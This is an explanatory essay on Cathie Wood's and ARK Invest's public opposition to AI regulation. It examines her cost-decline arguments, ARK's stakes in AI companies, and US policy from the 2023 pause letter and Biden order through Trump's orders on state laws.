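# Cathie Wood's public opposition to AI regulation

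## Who Cathie Wood is and why she favours free markets in technology

Cathie Wood is an American investor who founded ARK Investment Management, a fund company that buys shares in businesses built on new technology. She is its chief executive and chief investment officer. Wood has argued that heavy regulation of artificial intelligence comes too early and would hold back innovation, and ARK has argued that it would favour companies that are already large. Her direct remarks on AI rules are few and mostly short, and much of the reasoning behind them is in her broader comments on technology, costs and regulators.

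Wood is the first child of Irish immigrants. Around mid-2021 she told a podcast of Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, that her father, a radar engineer, had her learn programming at age ten or twelve. She entered the investment business in the late 1970s while still studying economics, and registered ARK with the US securities regulator in January 2014, according to ARK Invest Europe's *Quarterly Thematic Update* (2026).

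ARK invests in five technologies: robotics, energy storage, artificial intelligence, blockchains (the shared digital ledgers behind cryptocurrencies) and "multi-omics" sequencing, which reads DNA and other biological molecules. Wood explained the strategy in a May 2023 interview with the magazine *Fortune*, printed in full in *The A.I. future according to Cathie Wood* (Shontell and Thier, 2023). She looks five years ahead and aims for returns of at least 15% a year over that period, a target she admitted ARK had missed. Her investments returned about 159% in 2020. *AI is tech sector's 'biggest catalyst' for innovation* (Deschamps and Shin, 2024) reports that the flagship fund then fell by almost 68% in 2022. By April 2025 ARK's eight US exchange-traded funds, whose shares trade like ordinary stocks, held $9.1 billion, according to etf.com's *Cathie Wood* (2025).

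Wood calls the economist Arthur Laffer her mentor. He let her into a graduate class at the University of Southern California when she was an undergraduate. Laffer, whose ideas helped shape Ronald Reagan's economic policy, belongs to the supply-side school, which holds that growth depends mainly on people's incentives to work and invest, and that high taxes and heavy rules therefore slow it down. Wood did not trace her view of regulators to Laffer in either interview, but their views are clearly similar.

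She came closest to stating a general principle on the podcast, when the host asked about a proposed antitrust law in New York. She answered that by the time regulators see a problem in a technology market, "there's usually a solution on the way". For example, she said blockchains would give people control of their data and take the role of data aggregator away from Facebook, Google and Amazon. That has not happened, and ARK Invest Europe reported in October 2026 that shares of Meta, Facebook's owner, had rallied on hopes for its digital advertising.

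In July 2024 she applied the same idea to AI, comparing it with the internet of the 1990s. If governments had regulated the internet then, she told an audience in Toronto, "We wouldn't have Uber or Airbnb or anything like that." In the remarks Deschamps and Shin quote, she did not say which rule would have stopped those companies.

### Four kinds of constraint

"Regulation of AI" covers measures that work very differently. Under a licence, a developer needs the government's permission before training or releasing certain models. A pause stops everyone from doing a whole class of work for a fixed time. A reporting duty allows the work but requires the developer to tell the government about it. For example, President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to share the results of safety tests.

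In a voluntary slowdown, companies choose to develop AI more slowly without a legal order. Any company could do this at any time, but one that slows down alone may lose ground to its rivals. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) explained that the slowdown proposals AI companies floated in September 2026 therefore relied on cooperation and, to an extent, on government regulation.

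### Falling costs and the price of delay

Wood's economics starts from how new technologies get cheaper. ARK's models rest on Wright's law, which the aerospace engineer Theodore Wright discovered in 1936, as Our World in Data recounts. Each time the total number of units ever made doubles, the cost of a unit falls by the same percentage. In symbols:

C(x) = C(1) · x^(−b)

Here x is the number of units made so far, C(x) is the cost of the latest one, C(1) is the cost of the first, and b sets how steeply the cost falls. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b).

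In May 2023 Wood said the cost of industrial robots falls 50% with each doubling of cumulative production. Morningstar's *8 Big Claims in Cathie Wood's ARK Invest Outlook* reports the same figure from ARK's published outlook. A 50% fall means 2^(−b) = 0.5, so b = 1, and the thousandth robot costs a thousandth as much as the first. For battery packs Wood gave 28% on the podcast, which makes b about 0.47, so the thousandth pack costs only about 1/26 as much as the first.

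The 50% figure for robots also makes sense only if cost means the cost of the newest unit, but ARK Invest's *What is Wright's Law?* defines it as the average over all units made so far. With b = 1, that average would fall exactly as fast as the number of robots rose, so total spending would never exceed the price of the first robot and every later one would be free.

Wood is interested in the loop in which lower costs open new markets, new markets bring more production, and more production lowers costs again. She said AI training costs were falling by 70% a year and gave the model behind ChatGPT as an example. By her figures, it would have cost $800 million to train in 2018, cost $5 million in 2020, and would cost $500,000 in 2023 and $30 by 2030. The yearly rate of decline varies a good deal across those four figures.

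| Period | Cost of training the same model | Implied fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 to 2020 | $800 million to $5 million | about 92% |
| 2020 to 2023 | $5 million to $500,000 | about 54% |
| 2023 to 2030 | $500,000 to $30 | about 75% |

None of these is 70%. Seven years at 70% would bring $500,000 down to about $109, and reaching $30 takes about 75% a year. Earlier ARK research, which ETF Trends quotes, put the decline in costs at half every nine months, or about 60% a year. The difference between $30 and $109 hardly matters for her purpose, since both prices are very low. But the forecast assumes a faster decline than her own figures show for the three years before it.

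On this view, delay looks expensive, as a simple calculation (not Wood's own) illustrates. If training costs fall 70% a year, a training run that costs $500,000 today will cost $150,000 in a year. If the industry loses six months of progress, the run will cost about $274,000 instead, or 1.8 times as much, and costs will stay 1.8 times as high in every later year unless the industry catches up. The effect is larger when costs fall faster. Wood wrote in her October 2026 letter that the cost of inference, or getting answers from a finished model, was falling by more than 99% a year. At 99%, losing six months would make inference cost ten times as much as it would have without the delay.

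The illustration assumes that a rule which halts work also halts the fall in costs. Wright's law supports that assumption because it says costs fall as producers gain experience. Under Moore's law, a later rule of thumb for computer chips, costs fall as time passes. When output grows exponentially, both laws fit the data equally well, so a smooth yearly decline can't show which one explains it. RethinkX describes how Oxford researchers tried to separate the two effects using US military production in the Second World War, when military need rather than price set demand. Growing output explained about half of the fall in costs. If a six-month halt stopped only half of AI's cost decline (on a logarithmic scale), costs would end up about 1.35 times what they would have been without the halt.

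Wood's training figures also do not measure the loss that AI licences or pauses might cause. Her $30 is the price of reproducing a model that already exists, while licences and pauses mostly concern new and more capable models. A ban on those would still let people make the old ones cheaper. A pause would delay the next model and whatever it makes possible, and that loss may be large.

Wood's position draws on both the case for free markets and a separate argument about the harm of delay. Under the argument about delay, a six-month voluntary slowdown does as much harm as a six-month legal pause. Someone who objects only to government compulsion can accept the voluntary slowdown. A reporting duty involves compulsion but need not delay anything.

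### Harm that the cost curve leaves out

C(x) is the producer's cost, so it leaves out harm to people who neither make nor buy the product. Economists have long treated such harm as a standard reason for regulation. Wood acknowledges one harm of this kind. In 2023 she said that AI will displace workers, "no question about it", and that they will need retraining. The dangers that divide people over AI are far greater. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported on a researcher who left the AI company Anthropic over concerns that it and its competitors were acting irresponsibly, amid wider worries that the technology could escape human control. Cheaper training does not reduce a harm like that and may increase it, because anyone who wants to misuse a model can afford one that costs $30 to train.

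Brett Winton, ARK's chief futurist, gives the best answer on Wood's side. In April 2024 he said that the regulatory burdens of the 1970s had "effectively derailed" nuclear power, and that the same could happen to AI if people let their worries keep them from everything it has to offer (Ludlow and Lee, 2024, *Cathie Wood discloses OpenAI stake*). Excessive caution also harms third parties, such as a patient whose drug arrives five years late, a harm that regulators will not record.

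This is a fair point, and it puts a burden on anyone who proposes a rule. But neither Wright's law nor the history of nuclear power shows how much harm AI could do without one. The comparison with the early internet does not help much either. Waiting for a market solution is sensible mainly when society can repair the damage in the meantime.

### The cryptocurrency precedent

Wood had already seen American regulators fight the cryptocurrency industry, in which ARK invests. In May 2023, Alyson Shontell of *Fortune* asked her how she could be so optimistic about Bitcoin while the Securities and Exchange Commission was pursuing the industry. Wood replied that the United States was losing the movement "because of our regulatory system" and that "it's moving abroad". She cited Coinbase, a large American cryptocurrency exchange, which had set up in Bermuda to run a derivatives exchange and was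 looking to Singapore.

She did not extend the complaint to AI in that answer. Applied to AI, the argument would be that strict domestic rules push a technology abroad rather than stop it, so the country that wrote them loses the companies but keeps the risk. One exchange opening foreign offices is weak evidence for so broad a claim, and some of her other remarks suggest that regulation can be useful, including to the companies it covers. In the same answer, she blamed the collapse of FTX, another exchange, on fraud and on its being "centralized, opaque, and not auditable", failings that disclosure rules are meant to catch. On the podcast two years earlier, she had said that many cryptocurrency businesses wanted New York State's approval because it made them legitimate and helped them gain access to conventional finance.

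### ARK's stakes in AI companies

Wood has a financial stake in how AI is regulated. In September 2026 the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞 reported that she held shares in Tesla, SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic through ARK's public and private funds (*AI危機丨女股神:巨頭承諾放緩開發 對技術發展具正面意義*). ARK Invest's *ARK Venture Fund Portfolio* (2026), dated 30 September 2026, lists all four companies, along with Nvidia, Google and Coinbase.

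Tesla is the oldest of ARK's large bets, and the firm's flagship fund was famous for it by the time of the pandemic. The Venture Fund, which ARK launched in September 2022 to buy private companies as well as listed ones, already held SpaceX and Anthropic in April 2024. ARK's list gives no purchase dates, so the first Anthropic purchase can only be placed before that month. ARK told clients by email that the fund had invested in OpenAI "as of April 10, 2024". ARK invested in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, a month later, according to Capital Brief's *Cathie Wood's Ark invests in Elon Musk's xAI*.

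ARK Invest's *ARK Venture Fund 1st Quarter 2026 Update* (2026) records that SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and that ARK added to its holdings in SpaceX and OpenAI that quarter. When SpaceX went public on 12 June, ARK's space and defence fund received shares in the offering, according to ARK Invest's *The Space Race Is On…Own The Full Frontier* (2026). The Block's *Cathie Wood's Ark invests scoops up $17 million in Circle* reported that four ARK funds bought 181,830 more shares in August, on a day when the price fell by over 13%.

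These stakes have become valuable. ARK Invest puts Anthropic's valuation at about $4 billion in 2023 and $965 billion in 2026. The Venture Fund grew from $54 million in April 2024 to $711 million in March 2026, and ARK charges a 2.75% management fee on it. A rule that held these companies back would cost both ARK and its clients money.

That is a reason to check her claims, but it does not make them false. She was already dismissing antitrust regulators in 2021, well before ARK invested in OpenAI, which counts somewhat in her favour. In May 2023 she called foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that OpenAI and Anthropic sell, "commoditized" and expected the profits to go to firms with their own data. However, her main example of such a firm was Tesla, and ARK held Tesla shares throughout this period.

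ARK's financial interest could also give it a reason to favour regulation. If licences and compliance costs protect large established developers, as ARK has argued, they would protect OpenAI and Anthropic, and ARK is arguing against an advantage for its own holdings.

Wood looks for the motive behind other people's caution. In the *Fortune* interview, she remarked that Google says "we're aiming for safety", and immediately added that its "underlying business model will disappear". The same suspicion is fair when she speaks. It matters most for her judgement of how dangerous AI is, which nobody can check the way anyone can recalculate the training costs. On that question, the view of an investor with large holdings in the industry is weak evidence on its own.

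## 2023: the pause letter, licensing and the Biden order

Two calls to restrain AI reached a wide public in the spring of 2023. In March, the non-profit Future of Life Institute released the first, an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) and now usually known as the pause letter. Its signatories called on all laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose it if the laboratories did not agree to one quickly. Experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and work on existing systems could continue.

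More than 27,500 people had signed the letter by 5 May, including Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, which Wood was then calling "the biggest A.I. play out there". No pause followed, but *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023) reports that Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who helped lead the effort, had never expected an immediate one. He said his main aim was to make people feel safe asking whether AI should slow down.

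In May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a certain level of capability (Altman, 2023, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*). He was more definite in person, calling for independent audits, safety tests that a model must pass before release, and a new agency that could grant and revoke licences, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing.

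Altman said he had future, much more powerful systems in mind. He did not want the law to stop small companies, researchers or open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use and modify. He said the easiest way to separate the powerful systems from the rest was by the amount of computing that went into a model, but he would have preferred a threshold based on what a model could do, such as help someone create new biological agents.

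I found no readily available record of Wood reacting to the letter or to Altman's proposal. She may have done so, since she often talks about AI in public. On 2 June 2023, for example, she and two colleagues discussed "all things artificial intelligence" in her monthly video, according to the summary of ARK Invest's *In the Know* (2023). The summary mentions deflation and monetary policy but not the letter or Altman's proposal.

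She came closest in the *Fortune* interview, which took place in the same week as Altman's hearing and included her sceptical remark about Google's appeal to safety. In Shontell and Thier's published transcript, she also said that Google had some of the best AI minds in the world and "should have been first to market". She said Google would explain its lateness partly by the innovator's dilemma, in which a successful company hesitates to sell a product that undercuts its main one. But she was talking about one company's excuse, and regulation came up in the interview only in connection with cryptocurrency.

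### Thanks to Marc Andreessen

In June 2023 Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published an essay called "Why AI Will Save the World". Wood thanked him on Twitter for his "perspective and inspiration" and wrote that AI could transform the lives of everyone on Earth, as Leaders reported. Musk replied to the essay by sarcastically asking how many years remained before AI killed everyone.

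Andreessen told Fortune (2023) that he wrote his essay because "hysterical" people were driving the demand for new laws. One section of Andreessen (2023) is titled "The Baptists and Bootleggers of AI". Economists use that phrase for an alliance between people who sincerely believe in a restriction and people who profit from it, as when preachers and smugglers both supported the American ban on alcohol. In a passage excerpted on buchman.co.il, Andreessen wanted governments to let big AI companies build "as fast and aggressively as they can", but not to let them capture their regulators or form a protected cartel. He thought the greatest risk was that China would come to dominate AI. Tegmark disagreed in his conversation with Albergotti, calling the problem "overhyped" and noting that China had cracked down on its own technology companies harder than America had.

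Wood's message, as Leaders quotes it, does not mention regulation. But the essay's politics are hard to miss, and a16z's *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023) summarises them as open markets rather than regulation. Wood also had a business connection to Andreessen's firm. A few weeks earlier she had told *Fortune* that ARK was offering its venture fund through Titan, which she called "an Andreessen Horowitz company". Her thanks are good evidence that she shared Andreessen's general outlook, but they are only weak evidence of what she thought about licences.

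### ARK's newsletter on the Biden order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. ARK responded a week later in its newsletter (ARK Invest, *#391*). The item has no byline, but Benzinga's *Cathie Wood's Ark Invest Says Joe Biden's AI Executive Order* attributes it to ARK's Brett Winton. Two other ARK employees, Kim and Korus, discussed the order on the firm's podcast (*Block, AI Regulation, and SpaceX's Starlink*). Wood may well have agreed with Winton, but she did not write the item.

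The order did not require anyone to obtain a licence to train or release a model. Its main duty for developers, set out in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), was to report. Companies building the most powerful general-purpose models had to tell the government about:

- their training plans and the security around them
- who held the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, and how they protected them
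- the results of tests in which people deliberately try to make the model do harm

Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

If a leading AI chip of 2023 performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, reaching the main threshold of 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost roughly $140 million.

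ARK's description of the order was a little too broad. Winton wrote in the newsletter that cloud companies would have to check their customers' identity and monitor their behaviour, but the order directed the Commerce Department to propose such rules only for foreign customers. Winton also wrote that large models faced testing requirements, but until official guidance on testing existed, companies only had to report the results of tests they had chosen to run.

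ARK's main claim was that the order would probably benefit OpenAI and Anthropic "at the expense of 'scrappier' open-source efforts". But the reporting duty would have applied to almost none of these efforts, because they do not spend $140 million on one training run. The order also stated a policy of promoting a competitive market in which small developers could thrive, though it gave them no enforceable rights.

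ARK had better reason to worry about what might come next. Commerce could change the threshold, and as chips get cheaper, even a fixed threshold would cover progressively smaller companies. The order also directed the Department of Homeland Security to recommend ways to oversee models that could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, including oversight of the models' "publication". Limits on publication would affect open-source developers most. Even the reporting duty would have been awkward for a large open-source developer, which would have had little to report about protecting weights it gives to everyone.

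**Closing off technical paths.** Winton warned that regulating neural networks so early "could foreclose important technological pathways". That can happen when a rule favours one technique or makes experiments too expensive. The reporting duty mostly did neither, since new ideas usually start with small experiments, far below 10^26 operations. The exception was biology, where the threshold was 10^23 operations. At the same prices, that much computing cost about $140,000, which a start-up can afford, so the paperwork could have been a burden. ARK did mention that the order was strict about biological data, but wrote more about spreadsheets.

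ARK said the definition of AI was so broad that "even a simple Excel spreadsheet" might qualify, which is partly right. The definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, and that build models from their inputs by automated analysis. A spreadsheet that fits a trend line to sales figures and forecasts next year's might count, but a household budget would not.

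But the order took that definition from a law that Congress enacted in January 2021. More importantly, meeting the definition did not trigger the reporting duty, which depended on the computing thresholds. ARK asked readers to imagine what would have happened to Excel if dozens of federal agencies had overseen its development, but nothing in the definition gave agencies that power. Much of the order instructed the agencies themselves, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* classifies it as applying mainly to government rather than the private sector.

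Winton thought that a world with fewer suppliers of intelligent software "could prove more brittle, perhaps dangerously so". Supporters of regulation had a similar worry. At the Senate hearing, Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who supported a new agency, said he feared "a kind of technocracy combined with oligarchy". Altman saw dangers in having few companies at the frontier, but he also saw benefits, including that fewer developers would need careful watching.

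Who is right depends on the kind of failure. If thousands of hospitals and banks rely on one model, they share its faults, and more suppliers would limit the damage. ARK considered only this kind of failure. But if one careless developer can cause a catastrophe, having more developers raises the risk. If each has an independent 1% chance of causing one, the chance that at least one does is about 4% with four developers and about 18% with twenty.

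ARK wrote that the order could vanish if the administration changed, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, as CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* records. The forecast was good, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim about OpenAI and Anthropic. ARK expected oversight to shift profits towards the makers of foundation models "over time", and an order that lasted less than fifteen months had little time to do that.

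### Does regulation protect the largest companies?

ARK's complaint about open-source developers is an example of the entrenchment argument, which holds that compliance costs fall hardest on small and open developers and so protect large established ones. It has four premises:

1. Complying costs a small developer about as much as a large one.
2. The rule applies to small and open developers.
3. The cost is high enough to drive some of them out or keep them from entering.
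4. Without the rule, they would have been serious competitors.

The premise about costs is plausible. If a company needs $1 million of lawyers and engineers to comply, that adds less than 1% to the cost of a $140 million training run but a third to that of a $3 million project. An exempt project has no compliance costs, though, so the argument works poorly against the Biden order, whose main threshold exempted almost everyone ARK wanted to protect.

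The argument works better against licensing. Altman offered small developers an exemption too, but a newcomer who wanted to compete with OpenAI would eventually pass the threshold and have to wait for permission, while OpenAI was already above it. A regulator can also refuse a licence, whereas a reporting duty gives it no such power. And the established companies would have considerable influence over the regulator. When Senator John Kennedy asked who might be qualified to run the new agency, Altman offered to send recommendations, according to the Tech Policy Press transcript.

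The pause would probably have made entrenchment less likely. It would have applied only to systems more powerful than GPT-4, so OpenAI would have had to stop while its rivals caught up. An investor worried about entrenchment had some reason to like the letter, at least if the pause ended after six months.

Company size also did not reliably predict who wanted rules. Christina Montgomery of IBM told the same hearing that she did not think a new agency was necessary. Benzinga recalled that Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, had compared strict AI regulation to communist Romania's licences for typewriters. Emad Mostaque, however, signed the pause letter while running Stability AI, which was known for its open models. The entrenchment argument could still hold if licences protect whichever company is ahead, since IBM and Meta were not ahead in 2023. Altman's later conduct complicates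 that defence. By May 2025, when OpenAI had an even larger business to protect, his message to Congress was "worlds away" from his call for licences, according to Fortune (2025). The political climate had also changed, so this shift does not settle what he wanted in 2023.

Events have least supported the premise that small developers would otherwise have competed. *Cathie Wood says the AI race has already shrunk* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that in September 2025 Wood said the number of companies truly competing in large language models had shrunk to four, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google, and might eventually fall to two. She pointed to larger companies buying smaller ones for their staff, and SlashGear's *CEO Says AI Boom's 'Big Four' Companies Could Soon Shrink To Two* reported that she saw profitability as the test for the survivors. When she spoke, the Biden order was no longer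 in force and no federal law imposed safety duties on AI developers.

ARK later gave a similar explanation. *Cathie Wood's ARK Warns Of AI Hunger Games* (Kollmann, 2026) quoted Frank Downing, an ARK research director, who gave Inflection AI as an example of what happens to companies that fall behind. Inflection raised more than $1 billion but failed to train a competitive model, and Microsoft absorbed its team. Downing also said that computing power was in short supply. If $1 billion is not enough to stay competitive, the cost of filing reports is unlikely to decide which companies succeed. Regulation could still worsen the concentration that was already happening without it.

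In May 2023, Wood had called foundation models commoditized and even "free", and thought AI could instead create "winner-take-most" markets for companies with their own data. Six months later, ARK's newsletter took nearly the opposite view, that foundation models already seemed likely to earn a disproportionate share of AI profits over the next ten years, even without the order. By September 2025, Wood was describing customers who paid $200 a month for AI services and others who paid $2,000 or more to replace people with PhDs, prices that don't fit her earlier description of the models as commodities.

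Her earlier view also had some support. In the same interview, Shontell brought up a leaked Google memo that said the company had no "moat", or lasting protection from competitors. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are one reason a lead may be hard to protect. If a free model is nearly as good as the leading one, the leader can't charge much more for long. A few companies may therefore lead in AI without keeping most of the profits.

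Strict American rules might also help foreign developers. Kimi, for example, is a Chinese family of open-weight models. An American licensing requirement would bind Kimi's American competitors but could not easily stop people from downloading Kimi.

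## 2024 and 2025: deregulation in the United States and the comparison with Europe

In June 2024 Wood told the YouTuber Kevin Paffrath that she would vote for Donald Trump, who had already promised to cancel the Biden order. She cited his economic record, called herself "a voter when it comes to economics", and agreed with Laffer that Trump had been the best president for the economy in a century until the pandemic. Confino (2024), in *ARK Invest CEO Cathie Wood says Trump has her vote*, reported that Paffrath took the interview down and apologised after Wood told him it missed the nuance of her political views. Confino quotes nothing from Wood about AI.

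She turned to AI after the election. On 1 December 2024 she told CNN's *Inside Politics* that crypto and AI were among the technologies the United States must "seize and harness", as it had done with the internet. She said a change in the regulatory system with those two "as prime focuses" would be "quite meaningful", according to Bloomberg's *Cathie Wood Welcomes Looser Regulation Heralded by Trump Return* (2024). CNN's *Transcripts for December 01, 2024* (2024) lists the programme without a transcript, so Bloomberg's short report is the best available record. In it she complains of "too much regulation" of cryptocurrency but names no AI rule she wanted repealed.

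Her later remarks were similar. In April 2025 she wrote that the economic damage from Trump's tariffs was a "clarion call for tax cuts, deregulation, and lower interest rates" (Fortune, 2025). In May she said the country had been "at risk of losing innovation", again citing digital assets as her example (Kollmeyer, 2025, *Here's the most unappreciated AI beneficiary right now*).

She also wanted looser merger control. In Bloomberg's *Cathie Wood Predicts a Wave of Startup M&A After Trump Election* (2024), she said the Federal Trade Commission had "prevented" mergers and acquisitions, and she expected that to change. This is in tension with ARK's worry that regulation would concentrate control of AI, because looser merger control lets large companies buy their possible rivals, as Wood later saw happening in large language models. But investors also put more money into start-ups when they expect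 to be able to sell them.

### "Now is not the time to regulate it heavily"

In late January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed investors with a cheap open-weight model, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 fell 3% in a day. Wood gave Bloomberg TV an interview that week. Catelli (2025), in *Cathie Wood welcomes AI competition as DeepSeek could lower costs*, reported her view that lighter regulation under Trump would spur innovation. Wood said American regulation had "started to intrude" on a technology that was at the stage the internet had reached in the early 1990s. "Now is not the time to regulate it heavily," she added.

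Taken literally, that leaves room for light rules now and heavier ones later. Some of her other remarks support that reading. Benzinga's *Cathie Wood*, an article on a Bloomberg interview the same week, reported that she expected Trump to bring more regulatory clarity to cryptocurrency and saw this as a benefit. She also wants national rules for self-driving cars.

Wood may have meant the Biden order when she spoke of what had "started to intrude". It was the most prominent federal measure, and Trump had revoked it the week before. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent version of the order's reporting duty but never finished it. If Wood meant the order, she regarded even a reporting duty as an intrusion, and her word "heavily" suggests she thought it a serious one. She may instead have been thinking of state legislation. In 2024 Colorado passed a law on AI in decisions such as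 hiring and lending, and California's legislature passed a safety bill for the largest models, which the governor vetoed.

Her remarks in Toronto six months earlier don't settle the question either. Deschamps and Shin quote her phrase "light touch", but as a description of what the technology industry was aiming for. Her comments on cars and cryptocurrency suggest that she welcomes rules that tell a business what it may do and dislikes rules that slow a product down, but she has not made this distinction for AI.

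### How the United States regulated the early internet

The internet of the early 1990s was partly a government project. The National Science Foundation paid for the main American backbone network and restricted commercial traffic on it, then retired the network in 1995 when private carriers could take over.

Congress wrote most of the important laws in the following few years. In 1996 it passed Section 230, which generally protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post. In 1998 it barred new taxes on internet access and protected websites from copyright claims if they removed infringing material when asked. The Clinton administration's 1997 policy was that the private sector should lead and that any rules should be minimal and predictable. Congress also passed some restrictions, such as a 1998 law that made websites get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from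 children under 13.

So the United States did regulate the internet, lightly, and much of that regulation helped the companies. That history fits the phrase "not heavily" better than it fits Wood's remarks in Toronto, where she imagined the damage if governments had regulated the internet at all. Uber and Airbnb, two of her examples there, are also odd choices, because their main legal fights were with cities over taxi and housing rules older than the companies, and both grew very large anyway. Her other example, the media industry, works better because a site like YouTube could hardly have let anyone upload a video if it had been liable for every one.

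The comparison with AI holds in one important way, because lawmakers could easily make the same sort of mistake with AI that they made with the internet. In 1993 they could not have foreseen most of what people would do online, and when Congress did act early, it sometimes acted badly. In 1996 Congress criminalized showing "indecent" material to minors online, in terms so broad that the Supreme Court struck down the ban a year later.

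The comparison with the early internet holds less well on speed. About 14% of American adults were online in 1995, according to the Pew Research Center. In December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI reported 300 million weekly users. The early web mostly let people publish and find information. By the time Wood spoke, AI models were writing working software, and their developers were testing whether the models could help someone make a biological weapon.

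Wood's own figures make the problem worse. In February 2025 she told Morningstar that the cost of developing "inference models" was falling by 85% to 95% a year (Baselli, 2025, *ARK's Cathie Wood on Musk, Trump, DeepSeek, and Bitcoin*). At 90% a year, costs fall 100,000-fold in five years, roughly the time the internet had between 1993 and the laws of 1998. If she is right about costs, AI will not stay long at the stage the internet had reached in the early 1990s. A policy of waiting then needs a criterion for when to stop, such as a level of capability or a number of users, and she gave none in these interviews.

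### DeepSeek as a case for competition

Wood welcomed DeepSeek, which many investors saw as a threat to American companies. "Lowering costs is great for the world," she told Bloomberg, adding that costs "were collapsing anyway". ARK's flagship fund owned Meta and Amazon, and she thought both could use DeepSeek's techniques to improve their platforms.

Three weeks later, she told Baselli that DeepSeek's costs were falling at about the same rate as OpenAI's and Anthropic's. She doubted the widely quoted figure of $6 million for developing DeepSeek's model, because nobody knew how much earlier training it had relied on. Even if the figure was right and American models had cost ten times as much, the difference would fit her trend, since costs that fall by 85% to 95% a year drop tenfold in nine to fifteen months.

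On this view, DeepSeek was an ordinary competitor that had arrived when expected, and the sensible response was to build better and cheaper models, which heavy American rules would have slowed. Wood held this view as Chinese models improved. In December 2025 she told Baxter (2025), in *ARK Invest's Cathie Wood*, that they were giving American ones "a run for their money" and that "competition makes us better". Early in 2026 she told Morningstar, in *Cathie Wood*, that China was about six months behind at the frontier and that the rivalry was speeding up AI. She also thought that American software companies had pushed China towards open source when they stopped selling there for fear of theft.

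Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, drew a different conclusion from nearly the same facts. In an essay that January, he argued that DeepSeek's model was an expected point on a falling cost curve, and that this made American controls on chip exports to China more important. He reasoned that companies spend what they save on training stronger models, so whoever has the most chips still gets ahead. Wood thinks a close race with China is good because it makes American companies faster. Amodei wanted the United States to have a long lead because he feared what China's government could do with powerful AI, especially militarily. Falling costs are consistent with both views, and Wood does not address the military question in her reported remarks on DeepSeek.

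### Trump's orders and the fight over state laws

On 23 January 2025, three days after revoking the Biden order, Trump signed another order telling agencies to review what they had done under Biden's policy and undo whatever stood in the way of American leadership in AI. He later called the Biden order an "attempt to paralyze this industry" in *Executive Order 14365* (2025). That is strong wording for an order whose main requirement for developers was to provide information. Wood was milder in her interview with Baselli, saying only that the new administration wanted to make sure government policy "does not get in the way of innovation".

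With the federal rules gone, the states became the main source of new AI law in the United States. Republicans in Congress tried to stop them by adding a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to Trump's tax and spending bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, and Congress later declined to include a similar measure in a defence bill, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026).

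Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order was intended to replace "50 discordant" state standards with a "minimally burdensome" national one. He told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money.

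A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so much depends on the courts. The task force was likely to argue, among other things, that the Constitution leaves trade between states to Congress and so limits how far a state may burden it. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI predicted that the best-known state laws on frontier AI would probably survive that challenge because they do not favour in-state companies over out-of-state ones. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft law for a national framework, according to WLF (2026), the blog of the Washington Legal Foundation.

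No comment from Wood or ARK on the moratorium or the December order is readily available. Her closest remark came in the Morningstar interview of early 2026, when she complained that self-driving cars faced "50 state regulators" and predicted that the government would move the rules to the federal level because cars cross state lines. She also had an investor's reason to favor federal rules, which she expected would let Tesla, ARK's largest holding, operate driverless cars in up to half of the major American cities.

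AI models cross state lines even more easily than cars, so she may well favour a single federal standard for them. But for cars she wanted federal rules to replace state ones, whereas the moratorium would have blocked state AI rules without replacing them. CSIS's *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership* makes the same distinction. It argues that conflicting state laws burden companies and that a federal law overriding them is a worthwhile goal, but that a moratorium with a promise of later legislation is a poor substitute. Small developers have the most to gain from a single standard, since they can least afford lawyers in fifty states.

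### What Wood has said about Europe

Wood does not seem to have commented publicly on the EU AI Act, although she has had many opportunities. ARK bought the European fund company Rize in September 2023, and the next month she called Europe and the UK "the most complicated region in the world". She was explaining why ARK needed local staff to sell funds there, though the remark could be mistaken for a complaint about rules. *Cathie Wood's Ark is pushing into Europe* (Hogg, 2023) listed the difficulties as languages, currencies, fees, taxes and a shortage of retail investors. When ARK launched its own European funds in April 2024, she spoke of strong demand and "long-term commitment", according to International Adviser's *Ark Invest Europe debuts its first batch of actively managed UCITS ETFs*.

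In September 2025 she discussed Europe's opportunities with the German journalist Gabor Steingart, and regulation may have come up. That December, in *ARK Invest's Cathie Wood on performance, Nvidia and China* (Baxter, 2025), she praised the chip-equipment maker ASML and called European defence start-ups "very interesting". When asked in the companion interview whether America was still exceptional, she said it was in innovation and expected new tax breaks to raise returns there relative to the rest of the world, but she did not mention regulation.

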